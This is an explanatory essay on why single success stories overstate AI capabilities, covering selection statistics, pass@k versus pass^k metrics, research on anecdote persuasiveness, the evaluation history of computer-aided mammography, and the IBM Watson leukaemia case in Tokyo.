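# Single success stories and belief in AI capabilities: what later evaluation found

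## What one success shows, and why it persuades

In 2016 doctors in Tokyo credited IBM's Watson, a computer system that searched medical research papers, with recognising a rare leukaemia they had missed in a patient. They changed her treatment, she improved, and newspapers in many countries repeated the story.

A success story like this describes one case in which an AI system did something impressive, and people tell it as evidence of what the system can do. Such stories have been told for decades about AI in medical imaging, chatbots, programming tools and mathematics, and they have often reached the public before anyone had measured how often the system succeeded. Some of these systems later did well in careful trials and others did badly, but readers could not tell from the story alone which would do well.

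People use a single case to support two different claims. An existence claim is that a system can do a task at least once. A reliability claim is that it does the task at a stated rate over a stated set of cases, for example that it names the right diagnosis for 80% of the patients a hospital refers to it. If the Tokyo doctors described their case accurately, the existence claim is true and nothing later can make it false. But a newspaper article about one success would be the same whether the system had made one attempt or a thousand. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the reliability claim, which requires the denominator, the number of cases or attempts from which the reported successes came.

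### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a tool succeeds in each case with probability p, and that success in one case does not change the odds in the next. The tool then fails in any one case with probability 1 − p, and fails in all of k cases with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k cases is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a tool works in 2% of cases, the chance that it fails in all 100 cases is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. A hospital that tries this nearly useless tool on 100 patients will probably have a true story about a patient the tool helped.

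Selective reporting means publishing successes more readily than failures, and ordinary motives can produce it without anyone lying. A doctor writes up the interesting patient, a user posts the one impressive screenshot, and a company shows its best run at the launch. When many people use a system, even rare successes can produce many stories. If a chatbot solves a certain kind of medical puzzle once in 10,000 tries, and a million people each try it once, about a hundred of them will have a true and remarkable story.

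The likelihood ratio measures how much such selection weakens the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Suppose a company is selling either a good tool that works 80% of the time or a poor one that works 2% of the time, and a reader does not know which. If the company names one case in advance, runs the tool on it and reports whatever happens, a success has probability 0.80 with the good tool and 0.02 with the poor one, a ratio of 40 to 1. After a success, a reader who first thought the two equally likely should be about 98% confident that the company has the good tool.

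If the company instead runs 100 cases and reports only the best, the good tool is almost certain to produce at least one success, and the poor tool will produce one 87% of the time. The ratio falls to about 1.15 to 1, so the same reader's confidence should rise from 50% to only about 54%.

| Cases tried before the best one is reported | Chance of a success story, 2% tool | Chance of a success story, 80% tool | Likelihood ratio |
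|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 80% | 40 |
| 5 | 10% | over 99.9% | 10.4 |
| 10 | 18% | over 99.9% | 5.5 |
| 20 | 33% | over 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 50 | 64% | over 99.9% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 87% | over 99.9% | 1.15 |

Ten unreported attempts before the public one are enough to reduce the ratio by more than four fifths, and someone preparing a demonstration could make that many in an afternoon.

More success stories are not necessarily stronger evidence. If a reader knows that a company ran exactly 100 cases, five successes are quite strong evidence that its tool is not the poor one, which would succeed five or more times only about 5% of the time. But in 1,000 cases, the poor tool would produce about twenty successes, all of which the company could use in its marketing.

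A few published failures, however, make a set of posts much more informative. Suppose that users post every success but only one failure in fifty. About half of all posts about the poor tool then describe successes, compared with 99.5% of posts about the good tool. One successful post favours the good tool by only 2 to 1. Ten posts picked at random, all of them successes, favour it by nearly 900 to 1, because ten posts about the poor tool would almost certainly include a failure. This holds only if the reader sees a random selection of posts, and social media feeds instead show the most striking posts first.

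### What planned attempts can establish

Even without any selection, one success is weak evidence about a tool's success rate. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many uses, captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. For one success in one planned attempt, the standard exact interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. It excludes rates below 2.5% because a tool that unreliable would succeed on a single try less than one time in forty, but it includes a rate of 3%.

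The interval narrows fairly quickly if the successes continue. Five successes in five planned attempts raise the lower end to about 48%, ten in ten to about 69%, and twenty in twenty to about 83%. The calculation assumes that the tester fixed the number of attempts beforehand and reported all of them, so it does not apply to ten successes picked from a longer series.

Buyers often care more about failures, and the rule of three gives a quick estimate of how high the failure rate could be after a run without any. If a tool handles n planned cases with no failures, the 95% upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. This is because a tool with failure rate q gets through n cases without failing with probability (1 − q)^n, and setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for q gives roughly 3/n once n is above about 30. (The rule puts the whole 5% on one side, whereas the interval from 2.5%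 to 100% allows 2.5% on each side.) Thirty cases without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as about 10%, and 300 with one as high as about 1%. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

Drug safety specialists have used this rule for decades, for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. If a drug company tested 3,000 patients but only 150 of them were over eighty, the limit for that age group is 3/150, or 2%. The same article describes regulatory guidance that is closely relevant to success stories. When a side effect is first discovered through voluntary reports from doctors and patients,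 companies must not use the rate of those reports to estimate how common it is. They must go back to the trials and divide by the number of patients there. This can make a side effect look more common than it really is, but regulators accept that because nobody knows the denominator for voluntary reports.

### Repeated attempts: pass@k and pass^k

AI researchers have developed two measures that correspond roughly to the existence claim and the reliability claim. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Pass@k came into use for programs that write code, where automatic tests can pick out a working version. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed pass^k for jobs such as customer service, where each customer gets a single attempt.

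The same results can produce very different values for pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and pass^3, the chance that all three do. Suppose a system tries one task ten times and succeeds six times. There are 120 ways to choose three of those ten attempts. Only 4 of them contain no successes, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. In 20 of them all three attempts succeed, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. The plain success rate is 60%, and a company could truthfully report any of these three figures.

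In general, for n attempts of which c succeed, and writing C(a, b) for the number of ways of choosing b things from a, the estimates for one task are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Researchers then average over all the tasks in the test. When k is 1, both formulas give the ordinary success rate. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and pass^k can fall steeply even for a system that seems dependable. A system with a 90% chance of completing a task will complete it twenty times in a row only about 12% of the time.

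Yao and colleagues tested AI agents (models that can take actions through software tools) on customer service for an imaginary shop or airline, with another language model playing the customer. The agent had to look up records, follow a written policy and change the right entries. A program then compared the final database with the one correct outcome. GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% when it had to succeed on all eight attempts at a task.

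Those scores are long out of date, but the relation between them is still informative. If the agent had had the same 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row on about 2% of them. It did so on 25%, so the tasks must have differed a lot, with the agent completing some nearly every time and others only occasionally. In 2024, a shop could have relied on the agent if its requests resembled the easy tasks, but not if they resembled the harder ones, and the 61% score was the same in either case. The customer's instructions and the database were identical in every attempt at a task. Only the wording generated by the two models varied, and that was enough to turn success into failure.

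Testers have been slow to recognize this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that many papers give only the single-attempt rate, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used. By contrast, *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a test of agents on business software, runs 507 tasks 20 times each, for more than 10,000 attempts. An agent passes only if it makes exactly the required changes. A crash or connection error counts as a failure, as it probably would for a customer.

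### What else a good test needs

A success rate means little without something to compare it with, such as the success rate of doctors working without the AI. A program that names the right diagnosis in 80% of cases would help doctors who manage 60%, but would make doctors who manage 90% less accurate if they deferred to it. Success stories usually include a comparison with specialists who missed the answer, but people tell these stories because the specialists missed it. Suppose that a program and a team of doctors are each right 80% of the time, and that their errors are independent. In 100 cases, there will be about 16 where only the program is right and about 16 where only the doctors are. Someone who collects only the program's wins will have about 16 stories of a machine that beat the doctors, even though the two are equally accurate.

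A medical test needs both sensitivity, the share of diseased cases it flags, and specificity, the share of healthy cases it leaves unflagged. When software catches a disease that doctors missed, that is evidence only about its sensitivity. A program that flagged every scan as cancer would have perfect sensitivity and catch every tumour that radiologists had overlooked, but it would be worthless because its specificity would be zero.

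External validation means testing a system on data from places that did not supply its training data. A program trained on one hospital's scans may have picked up features of that hospital, such as the make of its scanner or its mix of patients, that are associated with disease only there. Testing it on more scans from the same hospital will not reveal this.

A randomised trial assigns people or tasks by chance to the AI or to a comparator. When doctors choose whether to use the software, the keen ones may adopt it first, or they may use it only on their harder patients, so a difference in results could come from the doctors or the patients. With enough participants, assignment by chance evens out such differences, including those nobody thought to record. A trial can also measure what happens after the software gives its answer. Doctors may ignore correct advice or follow wrong advice, so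 a program that does well alone may still leave patients no better off.

### Why people believe the story

Newspapers print statistics too, and readers can use them. Stories still have more influence in the end, and memory seems to be part of the reason. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2022) ran an online experiment with 984 people. Each participant saw three imaginary products, each with a number of reviews, and guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review was positive. With no other information, they had reason to start from 50%. For one product they then saw a statistic, for example that 4 out of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they saw a story, which was a single randomly selected review with six or seven sentences about the customer's experience, such as a bad evening at a sushi restaurant. For the third they saw nothing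 more. Participants guessed immediately and again a day later, and earned bonuses for accuracy.

At first, the statistics moved guesses slightly more than the stories did, by an average of 20.6 percentage points against 18.3. A day later, the statistics moved guesses by only 5.6 points, while the stories still moved them by 12.3. When asked what they remembered, 61% of participants correctly recalled having read a story and whether it was good or bad. Only 27% did the same for statistics, and only 7% could give the actual numbers. The final journal version, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024), reports that the effect shrank over one day by 73% for statistics and 32% for stories.

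On the first day the participants adjusted their guesses by roughly the amount that probability theory recommends, since one randomly chosen review is some evidence about the rest. The result therefore doesn't prove that people are gullible. The participants went wrong overnight, because they forgot the better evidence faster than the weaker evidence. The researchers had also drawn each review at random and told the participants so, whereas the case of the leukaemia patient in Tokyo reached the newspapers because it was a success. A reader who treats that case like a random draw will form a wrong belief on the first day, and the belief will then last.

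Graeber and his colleagues ran further experiments to find out why, and they argue that similar memories interfere with each other. People confuse one set of percentages with another, whereas the sushi restaurant stays distinct. Consistent with this, the advantage of stories grew as the number of products rose from one to three to six. The advantage did not depend entirely on strong feeling, since participants still correctly recalled 49% of neutrally worded stories, compared with 27% of statistics. The gap also narrowed when the researchers asked people to imagine a typical review to go with a statistic, which suggests that people will remember a success rate longer if it comes with a representative case.

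All of this evidence concerns invented products and a delay of one day. Psychologists have long disagreed about whether stories are more persuasive than statistics in general. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* notes that earlier reviews favored stories, while an experiment and a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) favored statistics. Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, tried to resolve the conflict with a meta-analysis of 61 papers and found that the answer depends on how much the audience has at stake emotionally. Anecdotes persuade more when the threat is severe, the issue concerns health, or the decision affects the person making it, while statistics persuade more for mild threats, issues outside health, or decisions that affect other people. Booth (2020), in *UTA study*, a press release from the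 University of Texas at Arlington, quotes Ritesh Saini, one of the team, as saying that people make "more fact-based decisions when choosing for others".

If that is right, a story about a missed diagnosis should be especially persuasive, because it is about health, the danger is grave, and readers can easily imagine themselves as the patient. A manager choosing billing software for another department can attend to the numbers much more easily. In a summary for policymakers, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2023) say that statistics work better when people hear them shortly before they act. They also report that stories lose their advantage when many similar ones compete in memory.

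Even a brief story about one patient can sway opinions of a treatment about as much as the results of a large trial. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information*, Line, Jaramillo and colleagues (2024) asked people about vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches. Some participants read about an invented trial with 1,000 patients in which the injections worked for 87.3%. Others read only about Jamie, a patient in a trial whose symptoms had eased. The two groups ended up with similar opinions of the treatment. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison somewhat overstates the effect of a single story, because a reader could reasonably guess that other patients in Jamie's trial had also improved.

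Their other result is harder to explain away. Some participants read the 87.3% figure and then learned that Jamie, a patient in that trial, had not improved. This adds no information, since the figure already implies that the treatment failed 127 patients, and Jamie is one of them. Opinions of the treatment fell anyway, and they also fell in a repeat with more than 1,500 people. A diagram of 100 patients, coloured by outcome, raised overall confidence in the treatment but did not reduce the anecdote's negative effect. The bias can therefore work against a good tool too. A clip of an AI system making one absurd mistake, like a clip of its best moment, doesn't show how many attempts the system made.

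Not every experiment finds that anecdotes persuade. Michal, Zhong and Shah (2021), in *When and why do people act on flawed science?*, gave 87 students articles about badly designed studies of teaching methods, with or without a supporting anecdote. On a five-point scale, the students' willingness to adopt the method averaged 3.62 with the anecdote and 3.60 without it. What they already found plausible mattered more. They judged the evidence for tidy classrooms weaker than the evidence for exercise during lessons, yet were more willing to tidy the classroom. With 87 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The result also fits with the work of Freling and colleagues, since few people find lesson planning frightening. It suggests that a success story may seem persuasive partly because listeners already expected the machine to succeed.

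Correcting a wrong or irrelevant story undoes most of its effect, but not all of it. In *Learning From False Stories*, Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) showed 1,500 people an analyst's verdict on an imaginary company, sometimes with a short matching story, and then sometimes told them that the verdict was about a different company. The correct response was to return to their starting point. People who had seen only the verdict came back to within about 1 percentage point of it. Those who had also seen a story remained 4.2 points away and were more confident in their mistaken beliefs. About a third of the average effect appeared among people who said that the story had not influenced them. Beliefs stayed slightly further from the starting point after video than after text, although the added effect of a story over a bare verdict did not differ reliably between the two. With neutrally worded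 stories, the difference between story and bare verdict disappeared. The remaining effect is small, and corrections are still useful, but the participants had advantages that the public lacks, including a clear correction within minutes and payment for getting the answer right.

### When a single case is good evidence

One success should sometimes change a reasonable person's mind. In the earlier calculation, a success was weak evidence because we would expect one from either the good tool or the poor tool. It is much stronger evidence against the claim that a machine cannot solve the problem at all. Suppose that sceptics give a machine no more than one chance in a million of solving a problem on any attempt. The probability of at least one success in 100 attempts would then be no more than about 1 in 10,000, compared with 87% for a tool with a real 2% success rate. If the best of 100 attempts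 is a success, it therefore favours the 2% tool by more than 8,000 to 1, even with all the failures hidden. This firmly establishes that a machine can solve the problem, but it cannot show whether the tool's success rate is 2% or 80%.

A single success shows what a system can do only if the success is real, so someone has to be able to check the result. A laboratory test can confirm a diagnosis, and software can verify a mathematical proof line by line. If the proof is valid, the theorem is true no matter how many other attempts failed. Without such a check, fluent wrong answers can pass for right ones. If a system has no ability, but observers mistake its output for a success 5% of the time, the chance of at least one apparent success in 100 cases is above 99%.

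The value of a success depends partly on the number of attempts. A one-in-a-million event stops being surprising after several million tries, so the argument against the sceptics depends on knowing roughly how many there were, and whether a person steered the system towards the answer or picked it from many outputs. The number of attempts also affects cost. If checking is quick and cheap, a tool that is right 2% of the time can be very useful, because its user can run it a hundred times, keep whatever passes, and pay for the computing. Pass@k is a sensible measure in that case. But a doctor who receives a hundred suggested diagnoses, two of them correct, also has to investigate the other ninety-eight, with blood tests and biopsies on people who do not have the disease.

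## Computer-aided mammography: adopted first, measured later, 1998 to 2015

Radiologists in the United States faced this problem nationally when they adopted computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms (breast X-rays). The US regulator approved the first product in 1998, and by 2008 doctors there were using CAD for most screening mammograms. The first large comparison across many ordinary clinics appeared only in 2007. CAD from this period used much older technology than the programs in recent breast-screening trials, so its results do not predict how those programs will perform.

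### How the software worked

The first product was ImageChecker, from the Californian company R2 Technology. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), a laser scanner turned the film into a digital image, which pattern-recognition software then searched for masses and for microcalcifications, tiny specks of calcium that can be an early sign of cancer. The radiologist first read the film in the usual way, then looked at the software's marks, rechecked each marked spot and decided whether to call the woman in for more tests. The approval record from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 1998) gives the same sequence.

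A CAD mark, whether correct or false, could therefore help or harm a patient only if the radiologist believed it. Much of the early enthusiasm came from measurements of the share of cancers that the software marked, not the share that radiologists found while using it.

R2 said that radiologists overlooked as many as 15% of breast cancers and that ImageChecker detected up to 85% of those. CancerNetwork's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported that the device helped radiologists detect almost 88 cancers in 100, up from about 80. But Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that it was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist", and wondered whether colleagues would spend $179,500 on it.

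### The favourable studies

Doctors adopted CAD on the basis of a small number of published studies, rather than one anecdote. These studies had properly counted cases and favoured the software.

Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, went back to the earlier mammograms of women whose cancer had been found at screening, to look for cancers that radiologists had missed. Birdwell, Ikeda and colleagues (2001), in *Mammographic characteristics of 115 missed cancers later detected with screening mammography*, described what appears to be the same collection. Of its 1,083 consecutive cancers, 427 had an earlier mammogram, and in 286 of those a lesion was visible in hindsight. After a blinded review, 115 counted as missed. The researchers ran the detection software on the old films, and it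 marked a large share of the missed cancers.

R2 used results of this kind to make a claim about patients. Its approved wording was once that ImageChecker could lead to early detection of another 30,500 cancers for every 100,000 found by screening. In February 2002 the FDA approved a more careful claim of earlier detection for up to 23.4% of the cancers found in women who had had a mammogram 9 to 24 months before. *P970058 S012*, in the device database beudamed, reproduces the new wording. Its 95% interval, 19.4% to 27.4%, is what 100 cancers out of 427 would give, so the 23.4% figure probably comes from the same collection.

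Freer and Ulissey (2001) tested CAD on patients instead of archived films. They screened 12,860 women at one centre in Plano, Texas, where one of two experienced radiologists read each mammogram and then immediately looked again with the software's marks. According to Oncology NEWS International's *Use of CAD Increases the Early Detection of Breast Cancer by 20%*, the radiologists found 41 cancers alone and 49 with the software, and all eight extra cancers were early-stage. The share of women called back rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 154 more women. Many patients would accept about 19 more callbacks for each extra cancer found.

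This study was better than the retrospective ones because it included healthy women and reported false alarms. But the 20% gain is based on eight cancers, and chance alone would allow a true gain of anywhere from roughly 8% to 40%. The design also did not separate the effect of the marks from the effect of looking twice. A radiologist who knows that a second look is coming may also take less care over the first. Freer acknowledged that other centres might not get the same result and called for a much larger study.

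Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, calculated a similar figure. Radiologists had detected 377 cancers and missed 123, a sensitivity of 75.4%. Brem and colleagues added the 80 missed cancers that the software had marked correctly, which gave 457 out of 500, or 91.4%, and reported a gain of 21.2%. This assumes that radiologists would have acted on all 80 marks. If they had acted on half, the gain would have been about 11%. The headline of a 2004 press release from the Radiological Society of North America, *Computers Significantly Increase Breast Cancer Detection Rate*, relies on the same assumption. In the underlying study, the software marked 71% of missed cancers on old films, so that specialists "had the potential" to catch them.

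These studies had denominators, but the main figures in the retrospective ones counted only cancers that radiologists had missed. Those figures therefore favoured the software in the same way as stories about a diagnosis that specialists missed, and they could not measure false alarms. The studies of 2000 and 2001 also seem to share patients, so the second added less support than it appears to. Together the studies firmly established that CAD can mark some cancers that radiologists overlook. There was little evidence, beyond the eight cancers in Plano, of how many more cancers a clinic's own radiologists would find with CAD or how many false alarms would result.

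### Payment and adoption

In 2000 Congress considered raising payments for new mammography technology, mainly digital machines, under Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR* reported that manufacturers and a breast cancer charity supported the increase, while the American College of Radiology opposed it. The college's chairman, Harvey Neiman, warned Congress that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study, would be allowed to determine medical appropriateness".

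The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) set out new payments starting in April 2001. The law Congress passed included an extra $15 for scanning a film and analysing it by computer, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. The fee had reached $19.13 by March 2003, according to AuntMinnie's *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003).

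Adoption of computer-aided detection (CAD) followed payment more closely than approval. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, three years after its approval. They used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population by 2008, and for 83% in a research network covering several states by 2012.

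### The two large evaluations

Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published their evaluation in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in April 2007. They used records from 43 facilities in Washington State, New Hampshire and Colorado between 1998 and 2002, covering 222,135 women and 429,345 mammograms. They linked these records to cancer registries to count every woman diagnosed with breast cancer within a year, including those whose mammogram had looked normal. This let them calculate sensitivity, which requires knowing how many cancers were missed as well as how many were detected. Seven facilities adopted CAD during the period, all using ImageChecker. Fenton's team compared results at these facilities before and after adoption, and with results at the 36 facilities that never adopted it.

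After adoption, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. The number of cancers found hardly changed. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but that difference could easily be chance, since only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer. Fenton's team estimated that clinics using CAD called back about 157 extra women, and performed biopsies on 15 of them, for each additional cancer found. The results in Plano had implied 19 extra callbacks for each additional cancer.

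The team also measured overall accuracy by the area under the curve, the probability that a reader will rate a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. It was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, after adjustment for differences between patients, radiologists and facilities. One member of the team, Carl D'Orsi, had also worked on the study by Warren Burhenne and colleagues and held shares in R2, so the team that reported this unfavourable result included someone with a financial interest in the product. MDedge's *Computer-Aided Detection Cut Mammogram Accuracy* reports that Ferris Hall, in an accompanying editorial, called the study the most comprehensive analysis to date and its results surprising and disappointing.

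Lehman and colleagues repeated the comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine* with newer equipment and many more cancers. They analyzed 625,625 digital mammograms of 323,973 women, taken at 66 facilities from 2003 to 2009. In all, 271 radiologists read 495,818 of the mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without it, and 3,159 women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a mammogram.

| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, after CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
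|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Callbacks per 100 mammograms | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.10 | 4.06 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 mammograms | 14.7 | 17.6 | not reported | not reported |

CAD no longer produced extra false alarms, but it still showed no benefit. The confidence interval for the adjusted difference in cancers found ran from 16% fewer to 15% more with CAD, which excludes the 20% gain that Freer had reported.

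Among 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 89.6% without it and 83.3% with it. Lehman and colleagues advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup and radiologists may have used CAD on the harder films. They put the cost of CAD at more than $400 million a year.

### Why the results fell short

The software made too many false marks for a radiologist to take them all seriously. Lehman and colleagues worked through the most optimistic case, in which CAD raises sensitivity by 20%. For every 1,000 women screened, it would then reveal about one cancer that the radiologist had missed, but the radiologist would have to recognize that mark among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

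This difficulty was hard to see in test collections with many cancers. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 cases, 31 of them with cancer. The software marked 82% of the healthy cases. With its help, the radiologists identified cancer in 42.1% of their readings of the cancer cases, up from 32.2%, but they also called back 23.9% of the healthy cases, up from 16.9%. That meant 58 more correct callbacks and 118 more false ones, or about two false alarms per extra cancer detected. In screening, where roughly five women in 1,000 have cancer, the same changes would produce about 140 false alarms per extra cancer detected, close to the 157 callbacks in Fenton's estimate.

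Radiologists may also have relied on the software when it marked nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked. Another experiment found that the marks hardly influenced radiologists. Either response would prevent software that scored well on missed cancers from helping radiologists find more cancers.

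CAD was best at spotting calcifications, which often accompany ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct and may never become dangerous. Both evaluations found more ductal carcinoma in situ with CAD, though in Fenton's data the increase could have been due to chance, and neither found more invasive cancer. The increase could be read as earlier detection, though Fenton's team pointed out that it might do little to reduce deaths.

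Medicare's payments did nothing to correct the problem, because clinics received the same fee for each mammogram whether or not the software had helped them find more cancers. At the 2002 rate of $17.14, a clinic could recover ImageChecker's list price after roughly 10,000 mammograms, ignoring running costs.

### What the defenders replied

Supporters of CAD immediately objected to the 2007 study, as AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reported, and some of their points were fair. One was that Fenton's seven facilities had used CAD for an average of only 18 months, and radiologists may need time to learn which marks to ignore. But Fenton's team got similar results when they left out the first three months at each facility. Lehman and colleagues left out each radiologist's first year with CAD and still found no benefit, though they acknowledged that proper training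 might help.

The software was also changing. FDA records list updates that reduced false marks in January 1999 (beudamed's *P970058 S002*) and April 2000 (beudamed's *P970058 S006*). Fenton's data stopped in 2002, so they don't cover later versions. Muralidhar, Haygood and colleagues argued in *Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer* (2008) that CAD would become increasingly important if its designers dealt with its remaining problems. Software changes are a weaker objection to the 2015 study, whose data ran to 2009, although any evaluation that takes years will describe an old version. The fall in false alarms between the two studies is consistent with better software.

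Other replies concerned study design. Neither evaluation randomly assigned women to CAD, and some studies reached more favorable conclusions. Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* described a 2008 study that found higher sensitivity with CAD and only a small rise in callbacks. Health Imaging's *AJR* covered a controlled experiment by Robert Nishikawa and colleagues in which CAD raised radiologists' sensitivity by 10% and also increased their callbacks.

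Levman (2013) reviewed how clinical studies had measured sensitivity and argued that some had used a faulty comparison that understated the benefit of CAD. The definition of sensitivity allows such an error. Suppose 100 cancers come to light within a year and radiologists find 80 of them at screening, a sensitivity of 80%. If CAD reveals ten more that would otherwise have stayed hidden for years, those ten also enter the denominator, so sensitivity rises only two points, to 90 out of 110, or 82%, even though detection has risen by an eighth. The number of cancers found per 1,000 women does not have this flaw, but it did not rise appreciably in either evaluation.

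The best evidence in CAD's favour came from a British randomised trial of 31,057 women, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). It compared one reader using CAD with two readers working without it, and concluded that the single reader with CAD could be an alternative to the pair. This is an advantage for a screening service that pays two people to read every film, and a better result than Sickles had expected in 1998. The trial did not test whether CAD helps a single reader find more cancers, which was the benefit R2 had advertised to American clinics.

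## The Watson success stories of 2011 to 2016

Computer-aided detection had published studies behind it when it reached American clinics, whereas Watson came to medicine after winning a television quiz. In 2011 IBM's system beat two of the best champions of *Jeopardy!*, an American general-knowledge show. CBS News' *Artificial intelligence positioned to be a game-changer*, the transcript of a *60 Minutes* segment, describes a machine of 90 servers that IBM had spent five years preparing, partly by feeding it all of Wikipedia and thousands of newspapers and books.

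The win was better evidence than most success stories. IBM committed to the contest beforehand, the opponents were strong, and viewers saw Watson's wrong answers as well as its right ones. But it was evidence about answering quiz questions, which have one accepted answer that the host can confirm at once. A cancer patient may have several reasonable treatments, and months can pass before anyone knows whether the chosen one worked. In a clip that CBS replayed, Watson won a wager with an answer it had rated only 32% likely to be right, and an oncologist would want to know how often such guesses fail.

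IBM still took the Watson name into medicine, and told STAT, a health news outlet, that it saw health care as a $200 billion market. The journalist Janine Latus wrote in the University of North Carolina (UNC) alumni magazine that IBM "had a solution searching for a problem" and approached 20 cancer centres to find one. IBM first hoped to learn from patient records which drugs worked against which mutations, while UNC's researchers wanted Watson to analyse their patients' genomes and identify drugs to treat them. After a year without much progress, they settled on the narrower task of keeping up with new research papers and newly opened clinical trials.

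The quiz still shaped how people received the result. Ned Sharpless, who ran UNC's cancer centre, told CBS he had at first been sceptical of "the Jeopardy-playing computer". When a doctor told one of the centre's patients, Pam Sharpe, that Watson had studied her tumour, she asked whether he meant the computer from the show.

### The leukaemia patient in Tokyo

The story of the Tokyo patient spread in the first days of August 2016. A wire report in Business Standard, *AI used to detect rare leukemia type in Japan*, said AI had helped to save a patient whose disease "had gone undetected using conventional methods". HuffPost UK ran the headline *IBM's Watson AI Saves Woman's Life By Diagnosing Rare Form of Leukaemia*. Feldman (2016) generalized from the case in *Watson Proving Better Than Doctors at Diagnosing Cancer*, and wrote that doctors had been stumped for months until Watson found the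 answer in ten minutes. Monegain, in *IBM Watson pinpoints rare form of leukemia after doctors misdiagnosed patient*, wrote that her existing treatment was having little effect.

The doctor in charge, Arinobu Tojo, gave a more modest account to a Japanese newspaper on 11 August. The Japan Times' *IBM big data used for rapid diagnosis of rare leukemia case* (2016) reports that the woman, who was in her sixties, entered the hospital in January 2015 with a diagnosis of acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. Chemotherapy successfully attacked the cancer cells. Asian Scientist's *IBM's Watson Detected Rare Leukemia In Just 10 Minutes* (2016) adds that she recovered unusually slowly from the follow-up treatment, which led her doctors to suspect a different type of leukaemia before they turned to Watson.

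Watson sorted through more than a thousand mutations in her DNA and separated those that mattered for the diagnosis from inherited variants unrelated to the disease. The doctors then concluded that she had a leukaemia arising from myelodysplastic syndromes, disorders in which the bone marrow makes too few healthy blood cells. Tojo said his team would have reached the same conclusion by going through the data manually. Watson was faster, taking ten minutes instead of about two weeks, which can matter a great deal in a fast-moving leukaemia. "It might be an exaggeration to say AI saved her life," he added. He also said Watson still made mistakes.

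The case is still a real example of Watson succeeding, but the success differs from the one in the headlines. Watson quickly did work that specialists could do slowly, and nothing in Tojo's account shows that it found something they could not have found.

Despite the correction, David Kenny, the general manager of IBM Watson, told the story on stage at a conference in December, four months after Tojo's interview. According to Business Insider's *How IBM Watson saved the life of a woman dying from cancer*, he said that the woman had been diagnosed with leukaemia six years earlier and that Watson had discovered she had two strains of the disease.

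The product was Watson for Genomics, a tool for interpreting mutations. Kazuaki Yokoyama, a blood specialist at the hospital, led a report to Japan's health ministry that describes its use there from July 2015 (横山, 2018, *AI等のICTを用いた診療支援に関する研究*). Staff sequence the DNA of a patient's tumour and healthy cells and give the tool a list of the differences. It returns the mutations most likely to be driving the cancer, drugs that might act against them, and relevant clinical trials. The report lists diagnosing a disease first among the things the tool cannot do.

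The ten minutes were also only a small part of the time involved. The hospital began using Watson in July 2015, so the analysis came at least five months after the woman was admitted. Sequencing also takes time, and even by 2018 the hospital's fastest whole-genome result took four days from start to finish.

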